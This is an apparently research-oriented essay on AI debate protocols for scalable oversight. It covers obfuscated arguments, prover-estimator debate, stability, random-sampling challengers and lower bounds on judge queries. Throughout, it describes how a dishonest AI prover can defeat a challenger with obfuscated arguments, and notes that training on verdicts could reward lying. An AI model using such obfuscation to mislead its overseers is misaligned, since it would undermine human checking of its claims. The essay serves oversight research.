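**The challenger can test the prover on questions whose answers only the challenger knows.** *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, explores this idea. The challenger multiplies two primes of its own choosing and gives the product to a fresh copy of the prover. If that copy also claims the product has no factors in some interval, the challenger can reveal one and win. This works only if the challenger can create questions of the right kind along with their answers, and the prover can't tell them from the real ones.

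The essay gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to reverse. Some puzzles about these functions have solutions that are easy to check, but even the person setting the puzzle can't efficiently produce one in advance. A simpler option for the prover is to answer "I don't know" to every test question. The challenger would then have to show that the test was about as hard as the original question, and one of the researchers conceded in the discussion below the essay that they didn't know how to formalize this.

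Some later protocols ask the challenger to give probabilities instead of identifying a false subclaim. Others have the challenger sample subclaims according to how strongly they affect the result. Both approaches restrict the arguments that an honest prover can use.

### Slips and obfuscation

The formula (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup> covers both occasional slips and pure guessing, where ε = 50% for two-way splits, but the result depends heavily on ε. The illustrative figures below are for 20 halvings with one false bottom claim and assume that repeated debates are independent.

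| Error rate per split | Chance that one debate exposes the flaw | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 2 |
| 10% | 12% | 24 |
| 40% | 1 in 27,000 | about 82,000 |
| 50% (guessing) | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

Repeating the debate corrects for slips with little extra work. But if the challenger is guessing, repetition takes about three times as much work as checking each of the million bottom claims once. Even a challenger who picks the half containing the flaw 60% of the time needs tens of thousands of debates.

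Training also affects the two kinds of error differently. It should make slips rarer, but it reduces obfuscation only if the challenger learns to find the flaws, and the prover is learning too. Since the prover wins by creating splits that the challenger can't resolve, training may well make such splits more common. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that debaters would tend towards them in some settings.

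One way to tell the two apart is to give the challenger more time. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, one of the researchers suggested that mild obfuscation is common in tasks such as "find the best X", where a prover offers its best answer so far, knowing that more work might produce a better one. A challenger with extra computing time can often find that better answer, so one test is to run the debate twice, giving each side the extra time in turn, and see whether the result changes. Factoring doesn't allow this gradual progress, so a challenger could work a thousand times longer on RSA-2048 and still be guessing at the first split.

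## Can a protocol keep errors from growing on the way down?

The challenger fails on factoring because it has to name the false half at every split. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, removes that requirement. The challenger, now called the *estimator*, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. An estimator facing an obfuscated argument can therefore honestly report that one of the subclaims is false, even though it doesn't know which.

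### The rules

The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. Since the truth of one may depend on the truth of another, these have to cover every combination of answers.
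3. The aggregator converts them into an implied probability for the current claim, which the protocol compares with the estimator's earlier probability for the same claim. If the probability has moved in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the size of the move times a weight. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses that amount.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim.

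At the bottom, the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied probability. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses. If the prover says "about right", neither gains or loses anything from that comparison.

The weights grow on the way down. The judge's verdict has weight 1, the comparison one level up has weight 1/ρ, the one above that has weight 1/ρ<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The prover also receives a small opening reward, equal to 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the probability the estimator first gave the prover's answer.

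For example, suppose a prover truthfully claims that a program executed four steps correctly. It splits the claim into halves, both of which must be true. With ρ = 2 and a depth of 2, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The estimator lies and gives the claim a probability of 0%, which the prover says is too low.

The estimator can keep its estimates consistent by saying that exactly one half is wrong and that either half is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each half then gets 50%, the implied probability for the whole is still 0%, and the prover gains nothing. But the prover can then pick one of the halves and say that 50% is too low. To stay consistent, the estimator gives each of the two steps in that half 75%. The judge then checks one step and finds it correct.

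| Where the lie ends | Change in probability | Weight | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator admits at the first split that both halves are true | 0% to 100% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The estimator admits it at the second split | 50% to 100% | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The judge rules on the last step | 75% to 100% | 1 | 1/4 |

The lie halves in size at each level while the weight doubles, so the estimator loses the same amount wherever the lie ends. An estimator that told the truth from the start would have lost only the opening reward of 1/8.

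### Stability

The weights in this example work because an error can shrink by at most a factor of two on its way down. *Stability* generalizes this condition. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of the subclaims produce an error of at most ρe in the implied probability of the claim above, where an error is the distance from the correct answer, 0 or 1. This must hold however the estimator makes the subclaims depend on one another.

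Because ρ caps how much an error can grow at each level going up the tree, it also limits how much an estimator can shrink a lie by spreading it across subclaims. If the top claim is off by e, at least one of its subclaims is off by at least e/ρ. In a tree with d levels below the top claim, an honest prover who always follows the largest error will therefore reach an error of at least e/ρ<sup>d</sup> at the bottom, unless the estimator backs down along the way.

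The value of ρ depends on the aggregator and on how many subclaims are true. If all q subclaims must be true, the estimator can treat exactly one as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Its estimate for each subclaim is then off by only 1/q, but its estimate for the claim above is off by 1, so ρ = q. A majority vote is more stable. Li and colleagues give the example of a large vote in which two-thirds of the subclaims are true. A quarter of the true ones would have to be false to change the result, so ρ = 4.

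The table applies the definition to some small cases at a depth of 10. It assumes the same kind of split at every level.

| Rule and true answers | ρ | Claims at the bottom | Honest prover's minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 must be true, and both are | 2 | 1,024 | 1 in 2,048 |
| Majority of 3, all true | 1.5 | 59,049 | 1 in 86 |
| Majority of 9, 6 true | 3 | 3.5 billion | 1 in 177,147 |
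| All 10 must be true, and all are | 10 | 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Stability makes a large difference for the majority votes. With nine subclaims per split, the tree has 3.5 billion bottom claims, but an estimator can dilute a lie by a factor of at most 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. Bisection gets no such advantage because its dilution factor is 2<sup>10</sup>, exactly the number of bottom claims, so the smallest error is as faint as in a random search of the tree. The measure ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use to work out the minimum resources such debates need.

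### How an honest prover recovers its losses

An honest prover can lose a round and still finish with a positive total. Suppose the estimator in the four-step example starts at 50%, and the prover says this is too low. The estimator then gives probabilities for the two halves that imply 0%. The prover loses half of the first weight, or 1/8, because the probability moved the wrong way. But to reach 0%, the estimator had to give at least one of the halves a probability of 50% or less. The prover picks that half and wins back at least 1/4 over the remaining rounds. With the opening reward of 1/16, its total is at least 3/16.

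The proof of the general case is short. Let e<sub>k</sub> be the error in the estimator's probability for the claim under debate at level k, where the judge's level is 0. By stability, the new implied probability is within ρe<sub>k−1</sub> of the truth, because e<sub>k−1</sub> is the largest error among the subclaims. The prover knows the truth and predicts the right direction, so its expected reward at level k is at least

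(e<sub>k</sub> − ρe<sub>k−1</sub>) / ρ<sup>k</sup> = e<sub>k</sub>/ρ<sup>k</sup> − e<sub>k−1</sub>/ρ<sup>k−1</sup>.

The amount subtracted at each level is the same as the amount added at the next one down. Everything cancels except the first term, e<sub>d</sub>/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Including the opening reward,

expected total ≥ (1 − e<sub>d</sub>)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + e<sub>d</sub>/ρ<sup>d</sup> ≥ 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.

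So an honest prover can expect at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> whatever the estimator does. If the weights grew by less than ρ, an estimator could gain by making a large false move near the top and retreating from it in small steps lower down.

### How an estimator wins without finding the flaw

Now suppose the prover lies and uses the factoring argument to claim that a large composite number is prime. A primality test shows that this is false, so the estimator gives "prime" a probability of 0%. It can't tell which of the two ranges contains the factor, so it gives each a 50% chance of being free of factors. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

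After 20 such halvings, the estimator gives the remaining range about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor. If the judge can now search that range, the prover's best option is to claim that this chance is too high. The prover will be right almost every time and gain about a millionth of the final stake, but about once in a million debates it will be wrong and lose nearly the whole stake. Its expected gain is therefore zero, and it has earned no opening reward either. In ordinary recursive debate, this prover would have won nearly every time.

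The estimator succeeds here because the prover doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as *indistinguishability*, which means that over the whole range of questions, the prover should be unable to tell the true answers from answers drawn at random using the estimator's probabilities. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can be unsure whether it will rain and still give odds that nobody with the same information can improve on.

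The right probabilities are obvious for the factors but not in general, so the proof constructs them by repeated correction. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers, then searches for a test that a prover could carry out to distinguish these from the truth. If such a test exists, the procedure adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference and searches again. Online gradient descent, a standard method, guarantees that a limited number of corrections is enough. Each correction uses the prover's own abilities, so the finished estimator is a moderately sized program that calls the prover many times.

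Nobody could carry out this construction on a hard problem, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one. UK AISI suspects that any such construction needs exponential time. It lists two open problems, proving this and finding natural assumptions that would allow a faster construction.

### The two theorems

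Theorem 6.1 has a completeness half and a soundness half. The completeness half applies when the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and all its splits are ρ-stable. The prover's expected reward is then at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power.

For soundness, take any prover, honest or not, and any margin η above zero. There is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to

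P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η.

This holds even if the prover's splits are unstable and its subclaims are impossible to check. The estimator's size, meaning the number of elementary operations it needs, is at most proportional to

q · 2<sup>2q</sup> · n · d<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>,

where n is the length of the question and each operation may include a call to the prover. The factor d<sup>2</sup> comes from the estimator's own small errors. They add up over the rounds, much as a challenger's slips do in ordinary debate, so each round gets only about 1/d of the margin. The cost of precision grows with its square.

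Together, the two halves make honesty the better policy for the prover. A prover that always answers correctly can guarantee itself 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, while one that is wrong on a tenth of the questions can be limited to about nine-tenths of that.

Theorem 6.2 applies this to training. It uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the prover goes first, because the estimator in the proof is built for one particular prover. The equilibrium can be approximate, as long as neither player can gain more than δ/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> by changing its strategy. The honest strategy must also fail on at most a share δ/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of questions, where failing means that the prover can't answer some subclaim or that a split isn't stable. Under these conditions, the prover's answers are correct on more than a share 1 − 5δ of the questions.

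With ρ = 2, d = 10 and δ = 1%, the theorem promises correct answers on more than 95% of questions. The requirement is

δ/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> = 0.01/2,048 ≈ 0.000005.

Training must therefore bring both players to within five millionths of their best possible average rewards, in a game where a single verdict by the judge can be worth up to 1. The honest strategy may fail on only about one question in 205,000. This limit is so strict because rewards for honesty are small and penalties at the bottom of the debate are large, so one bad debate can cancel out the guaranteed minimum reward from about 2,000 good ones.

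Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has worked, since an average below a known threshold is a sign of failure. Measuring the average precisely enough could take a very large number of debates. If the rewards from individual debates had a standard deviation of 0.1 (an assumed figure), estimating the average to within five millionths would take about 400 million.

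The bound on the estimator's size is also very large in this example. With two subclaims per split and a margin η of the same five millionths, the formula gives about 130 trillion operations for each unit of question length, before any constant factor. Checking all 1,024 bottom claims in the tree would take far less computation. The bound describes how the required computation grows and may greatly overstate what a good estimator needs. UK AISI asks researchers either to remove some of the bound's factors, which come from depth, width, stability and target error, or to prove that they are unavoidable.

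### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the two players. They used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both players started as copies of the same small language model, with 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. Larger commercial models acted as the judge, voting several times on each bottom claim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to match the judge's answers, and trained the prover after every fifth batch using its rewards.

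Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration did not reliably improve. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even when given the full passage.

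Guan and Hou's experiment is too limited to show, as they conclude, that the problem is structural and that the theory's incentives do not carry over to gradient-based training. Small models that cannot split a claim sensibly fail the theorem's conditions before incentives matter, and the longest reported run, with the 8-billion-parameter model, lasted 120 training steps. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberate obfuscation. The experiment does show how far a real training run can be from the near-equilibrium that Theorem 6.2 requires. Guan and Hou recommend first checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and only then letting the two players adapt to each other.

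### The error in the first version

The first preprint, from June 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem, which Chen, Li and Xun, now coauthors, found and fixed. The problem was in the definition of stability, which limited changes in *conditional* probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits changes in *marginal* probabilities, the overall probability that each subclaim is true.

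The two definitions differ, for example, on an estimator that assumes exactly one of ten subclaims is false. It gives each subclaim a marginal probability of 90%, which is close to the truth if all ten are in fact true. But if the first nine turn out true, the tenth must be false under that assumption, so its conditional probability is 0%. The old definition counts this gap between estimate and truth as a large change, so a split could pass the stability test without being robust to it. Under the new definition, the change is only ten percentage points per subclaim, and the split has to withstand it. An estimator needs this kind of belief when it faces an obfuscated argument.

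The old definition also required errors to shrink as they moved up the tree, and the theorem assumed that they at least halved. In their post introducing the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should give, for example, 95% confidence in the main claim. In the comments, Barnes objected that this excluded any argument whose errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The corrected theorem covers such proofs, but with a weaker guarantee. When a claim is split into ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ = 10, so each additional level reduces the honest prover's guaranteed reward tenfold.

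Commentary from before July 2026 generally uses the old definition. UK AISI's list of open problems also uses it, and the requests in it for a better notion of stability predate the correction.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The soundness guarantee is an average over a range of questions. In the example with δ = 1%, the prover may be wrong on nearly 5% of questions, and the theorem allows all of those mistakes to fall on one subject. The estimator's strategy also depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues consider this a practical weakness because they expect training to be more stable when each player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does.

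The two players must also know roughly the same things. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both players have the same set of heuristics, as when both are copies of one model. A stronger or very different prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't defend against. In the factoring example, a prover that knew the factor could lead the debate straight to ranges that don't contain it and collect a small, certain gain each time.

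The number of subclaims, q, is another constraint, because the estimator's size bound contains the factor 2<sup>2q</sup>. The factor arises because the construction keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers. It is 64 for three subclaims, 262,144 for nine, and about 4 × 10<sup>59</sup> for a vote among 99 published papers. Stability often improves when a claim rests on many pieces of evidence, but the bound quickly becomes useless as their number grows. A few pieces can be enough if they agree, since a majority vote among three true subclaims has a ρ of 1.5.

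The protocol mainly sacrifices completeness. An estimator can defeat a true but delicate argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims, just as it defeats an obfuscated one. Suppose the number in the factoring example really is prime. An honest prover who argues range by range that it has no factors uses the same splits as the dishonest prover, and the estimator can give the same probabilities. After 1,000 halvings, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2<sup>1001</sup>, which is too small to affect training. The prover needs another argument, such as a proof that the primality test works.

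Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the splits are unstable. They also think it's reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on many rough human judgments all being exactly right. Scientists who pool the results of many studies often take a similar precaution, removing one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

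Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness, and the new protocol did not solve the original examples. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. In those cases, a judge could trust even a long and delicate argument.

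How much the restriction matters in practice depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. An honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what would count as independent evidence for that.

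Even an argument with plenty of evidence may contain an unstable step. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain one, including those that begin by spelling out a vague question. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows these steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at these steps do less damage than deliberate ones, so a weaker form of stability might be enough to guard against deception, but nobody has made this idea precise.

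## What is the lowest price of depth?

Prover-estimator debate lets a challenger win without knowing where the flaw is, but the challenger needs well-judged probabilities that nobody knows how to compute in general. Li and colleagues found a simpler method, in which the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using odds it can calculate from the structure of the argument alone. They also proved that if the judge is a black box, no protocol can check the same argument with far fewer questions.

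### The rules

The prover first answers the original question. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If the aggregator, applied to these answers, contradicts the prover's answer to the current claim, the prover loses.
2. The challenger calculates how easily wrong answers to the subclaims could change the result. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses.
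3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation. The next round is about that subclaim.

At the bottom, the judge answers the last claim, and the prover wins if its own answer was the same.

Suppose a claim's truth depends on whether a majority of the 99 papers in a field, at least 50, support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover has lied about at least 17. A challenger who knows nothing about the papers and draws one of the 66 at random finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If the prover had claimed only 50 supporting papers, the chance could have been as low as 2%. With a limit of ρ = 4, the prover would lose at once for offering the 50-paper argument because it is too delicate.

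### Fractional block sensitivity

A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would change the result if one reversed all of them together. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity measures how much room a split has for such blocks. Each block B gets a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that fits:

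maximize Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the total and the limits on it are simple weighted sums. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual puts weights t<sub>i</sub> on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimize Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, where Σ<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B, and every t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0.

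The challenger solves the dual and draws subclaim i with probability t<sub>i</sub> divided by the total.

If all q subclaims must be true and the prover says they are, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks weight 1 satisfies the first program, and giving each subclaim weight 1 satisfies the dual. Both totals are q, so neither can be improved and ρ = q.

For the vote with 66 supporting papers, the dual gives each paper a weight of 1/17, so that any 17 add up to 1. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, close to the total of 4 for a very large two-thirds vote. The first program reaches the same total by dividing the weight equally among all sets of 17. The next table shows the same calculation for other majorities among 99 papers.

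| Papers the prover says support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | ρ | Chance that one draw finds a lie, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 75 | 26 | 2.88 | 35% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The odds are equal in these cases because the papers are interchangeable. Suppose instead that a claim about a drug holds if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three analyses find an effect. The prover says that all four subclaims are true. The sensitive blocks are the data alone and any two of the analyses. The best weights are 1 for the data and 1/2 for each analysis, so ρ = 2.5. The challenger should therefore check the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time, which gives it at least a 40% chance of finding a lie if the conclusion is false. With equal odds, it would find forged data only 25% of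 the time.

Sensitivity also depends on the prover's answers. If the prover says that an "all must be true" claim fails because its third subclaim is false, ρ is 1, since the challenger knows which subclaim to check.

An arbitrary aggregator can have almost 2<sup>q</sup> sensitive blocks, and each adds a constraint to the dual, so the calculation can be impractical for a wide split. For votes, symmetry reduces the calculation to one division, so a vote among 99 papers is easy to handle here, unlike in prover-estimator debate.

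Fractional block sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read. Tal introduced it, and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) did so independently in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016) explains that it equals, up to a constant factor, an older measure called randomized certificate complexity. Aaronson defined the older measure in *Quantum Certificate Complexity* through a verifier who receives a claimed copy of some data. The verifier must check whether a function of the real data has the value that the copy implies, while reading as little of the real data as possible. It must always accept a perfect copy, and must reject at least half the time if the real data gives a different value. The challenger has much the same task in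 each round of a debate, where the prover's answers are the claimed copy.

Random checking takes much less work than establishing certainty. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) gives the standard ordering, in which fractional block sensitivity is never larger than certificate complexity, the number of answers one must read to be sure of the result. Being sure that most of the 99 papers support the claim requires reading 50 supporting papers, compared with a ρ of 3.9.

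### How often the challenger catches a lie

The proof needs only one step, applied at every level. Suppose the current claim is false, but the prover's answers to the subclaims are consistent with it. Some of those answers must be wrong, because the aggregator would return the truth if they were all right. Correcting all the wrong answers together would change the result, so they form a sensitive block. By the dual's constraints, this block has a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. The challenger therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and the next claim is false too. Over d levels,

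P(false claim defeated) ≥ 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

Seeing each draw before choosing its next split doesn't help the prover, because the same bound applies to every false claim it may have to defend. Unlike a challenger's judgment, the random draw has no weaknesses for a prover to exploit, and it works equally well when neither side can locate the flaw.

A single run usually misses, so the debate has to be run many times, with the claim rejected if the prover loses even once. The chance that R independent runs all miss is at most (1 − 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>)<sup>R</sup>. To bring this down to a target error δ, it is enough to have about

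R = ρ<sup>d</sup> ln(1/δ).

Setting δ to 1/n, where n is the length of the question, gives about ρ<sup>d</sup> log n runs, the figure Li and colleagues use.

With 99 subclaims per split and a depth of 3, the tree has 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 bottom claims. If ρ = 4, the challenger has at least a 1 in 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 chance of catching a lie in each run. About 190 runs, each with one question to the judge, are then enough to meet a 5% target.

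| Depth | Bottom claims, 99<sup>d</sup> | ρ<sup>d</sup> for ρ = 4 | Runs for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | about 190 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| 10 | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

At a depth of 10, checking every bottom claim would take nearly 30 trillion times as many questions as sampling. But sampling still takes 3.1 million questions, and each further level quadruples that number.

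The prover's work is also manageable in the shallow case. The prover answers 99 subclaims at each level, or 297 per run at a depth of 3, so 190 runs take at most about 56,000 answers. An honest prover has to get them right, because losing even one run gets a true claim rejected.

The protocol does not help with bisection. Both halves must be true, so ρ = q = 2, and picking a half with equal odds is the same as guessing.

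However, ρ<sup>−d</sup> is only a minimum. An honest prover wins against any challenger, so it is safe to let the challenger choose a subclaim deliberately when it thinks it has found the flaw. A challenger that errs on 1% of splits would catch a false claim in 82% of runs over 20 halvings. If the challenger chose deliberately in half of the runs and at random in the other half, the guarantee would require at most twice as many runs, and a skilled challenger would usually win much sooner.

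### What improves on prover-estimator debate

Both protocols need an argument in which the prover can answer every subclaim and every split is stable. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an average-case analysis was necessary. The sampling protocol nevertheless gives a worst-case guarantee that enough runs will expose any given false claim with high probability.

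Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. The honest prover always wins when its claim is true, and the honest challenger wins with high probability over repeated runs when the claim is false. The challenger needs only the aggregator and the prover's answers, whereas the estimator needs a strategy built for one particular prover.

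Training would still have to work with a weak signal. At depth 3 with ρ = 4, a prover that lies about the original question may win 63 of 64 debates, while an honest prover wins all 64. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that developers would need to run on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates to get a useful signal.

Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but they report no training runs that test this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution because it points out that a winning strategy can exist even when training can't find it. In its model, debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after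 a fixed number of mistakes. A dominant strategy removes the need to adapt to an opponent, but the prover still has to learn what is true.

### Why other protocols can't do much better

To find the least work that checking requires, Li and colleagues treat the judge as a black box, so one can ask it questions but can't inspect how it arrives at its answers. To make checking as easy as possible, they combine the judge and an honest challenger into a single checker, which sees the whole tree in advance, can talk to the prover for as long as it likes, and can choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. They count only m, the number of questions the checker asks the black box.

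If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker whose chance of error is at most δ needs

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρ<sup>d</sup>.

In a tree of depth 3 where every split is a 66-to-33 vote, the exact value of ρ is 66/17. With this value, the checker needs at least 53 questions for a 5% chance of error. The sampling protocol takes 174, so no protocol could reduce the number of questions on this tree by more than a factor of about three.

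The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single vote. Suppose that 66 of the 99 papers really support the claim, and that a checker has time to read one. It may be more likely to read some papers than others, so take the 17 supporting papers it is least likely to read. Its chance of reading one of them is at most 17/66, or 26%. Imagine a second world in which those 17 papers are flawed and everything else is the same. The claim is false in that world, but at least 74% of the time the checker sees the same evidence in both worlds and has to give the same verdict. If it reads m papers, its chance of noticing a difference is at most 17m/66.

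Those 17 papers are a *light block*, a sensitive block that gets little of the checker's attention. Every split has one. If we draw a block at random in proportion to the weights w<sub>B</sub> from the first linear program, each subclaim falls inside it with probability at most 1/ρ. The drawn block therefore gets at most a share 1/ρ of the checker's attention on average, so at least one block gets no more than that.

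In a tree with d levels of splits, we can pick a light block at the top split, then a light block below each subclaim in it, and so on to the bottom. The share of the checker's attention shrinks by a factor of at least ρ at each level, so the bottom answers we reach this way get at most 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> of it. Reversing those answers still reverses the original claim.

The multiplication from level to level depends on the fractional measure. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only blocks that don't overlap, and several earlier papers wrongly assumed that it multiplies in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues corrected one case, a function of six inputs with a block sensitivity of 4. When the function is repeatedly nested inside itself, its block sensitivity grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level instead of 4. Over ten levels, using 4 would underestimate the total by more than a factor of three.

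The bound is *instance-wise*: it applies to every tree with the stated sensitivity, not just to specially constructed hard ones. More rounds of conversation with the prover don't help either. Aaronson cites a related result by Raz and colleagues that the required number of queries stays the same for any number of rounds with a single prover. But the prover may be able to find a different argument for the same claim, with fewer levels or more stable splits, and the number of queries needed then depends on that argument.

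### What could get around the bound

**The bottom questions may overlap.** The proof assumes they are all distinct. If a claim has 99 subclaims that all depend on the same fact, the judge needs to check only that fact. If a tree with 970,299 bottom claims contains only 40 different questions, the judge can answer all 40, fewer than the 53 the bound would require if the questions were distinct. Real arguments often reuse the same data and assumptions, so the judge may need to answer far fewer than ρ<sup>d</sup> questions.

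**The debaters can do the searching instead of the judge.** The bound counts questions from the challenger and the judge together. In theory, the debaters can also consult the judge's opinions. In practice, they might do this through a model that predicts human verdicts. Li and colleagues note that the 2023 doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would then need only one question from the judge. But the computing time would still grow as q<sup>d</sup>, which is impractical for most trees.

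**The judge may have structure that a protocol can use.** The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. The method rewrites the computation as polynomials and evaluates them at points that don't correspond to any real question. This works for a program, but a person can't give a meaningful answer to a question that lies "between" two others. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods will work for human judgment, because you would essentially have to read the code that produces it.

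Other black boxes may be easier to use. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, one question to it is enough, even with a single prover, if that prover has limited computing power. Any database can be converted into this form. They see this as a first step towards handling black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but nobody has shown that human judgment has such a structure. For computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers, they also give protocols that use spot checks.

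Limiting the prover's computing power is not enough on its own. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that there is no general method for giving short proofs of computations that consult a random black box. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover and only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

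**The challenger may know where flaws are likely to be.** The lower bound allows any pattern of wrong answers, including errors in exactly the 17 papers the checker is least likely to read. Real flaws are less well hidden. Several bad papers may come from the same laboratory, and a challenger who knows this can look there first. A prover with limited computing power may also be unable to work out which lies would be hardest to find. Li and colleagues suggest that a challenger able to solve the same problems as the prover might exploit the prover's limits, but they leave open whether any protocol can turn this into a guarantee.

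## Does honesty still win when the honest debater makes mistakes?

Prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol protect a true claim only if the honest prover can answer all, or nearly all, of the subclaims in its tree. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the theory may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and asked whether debaters could manage with answers that are only approximately right. UK AISI still lists a version of this question as open. It asks whether the prover in prover-estimator debate, which relies on accurate probabilities to know which subclaim to pursue, could manage with less accurate ones.

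### When both sides make mistakes

The formula (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup> gave the chance that an error-prone challenger defeats a false claim. The same reasoning applies to an error-prone prover with a true claim. The model here is again not a published result. It assumes that the honest debater, on whichever side, errs independently with probability ε at each level, that the dishonest opponent exploits every error and makes none, and that the judge rules correctly. Then

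P(true claim passes) = (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup>,  P(false claim passes) = 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup>.

| Depth, at ε = 1% | True claims that pass | False claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 82% | 18% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |

At 69 levels, or about 0.69/ε in general, the verdict carries no information. In deeper debates, false claims pass more often than true ones, so training on the verdicts would reward lying.

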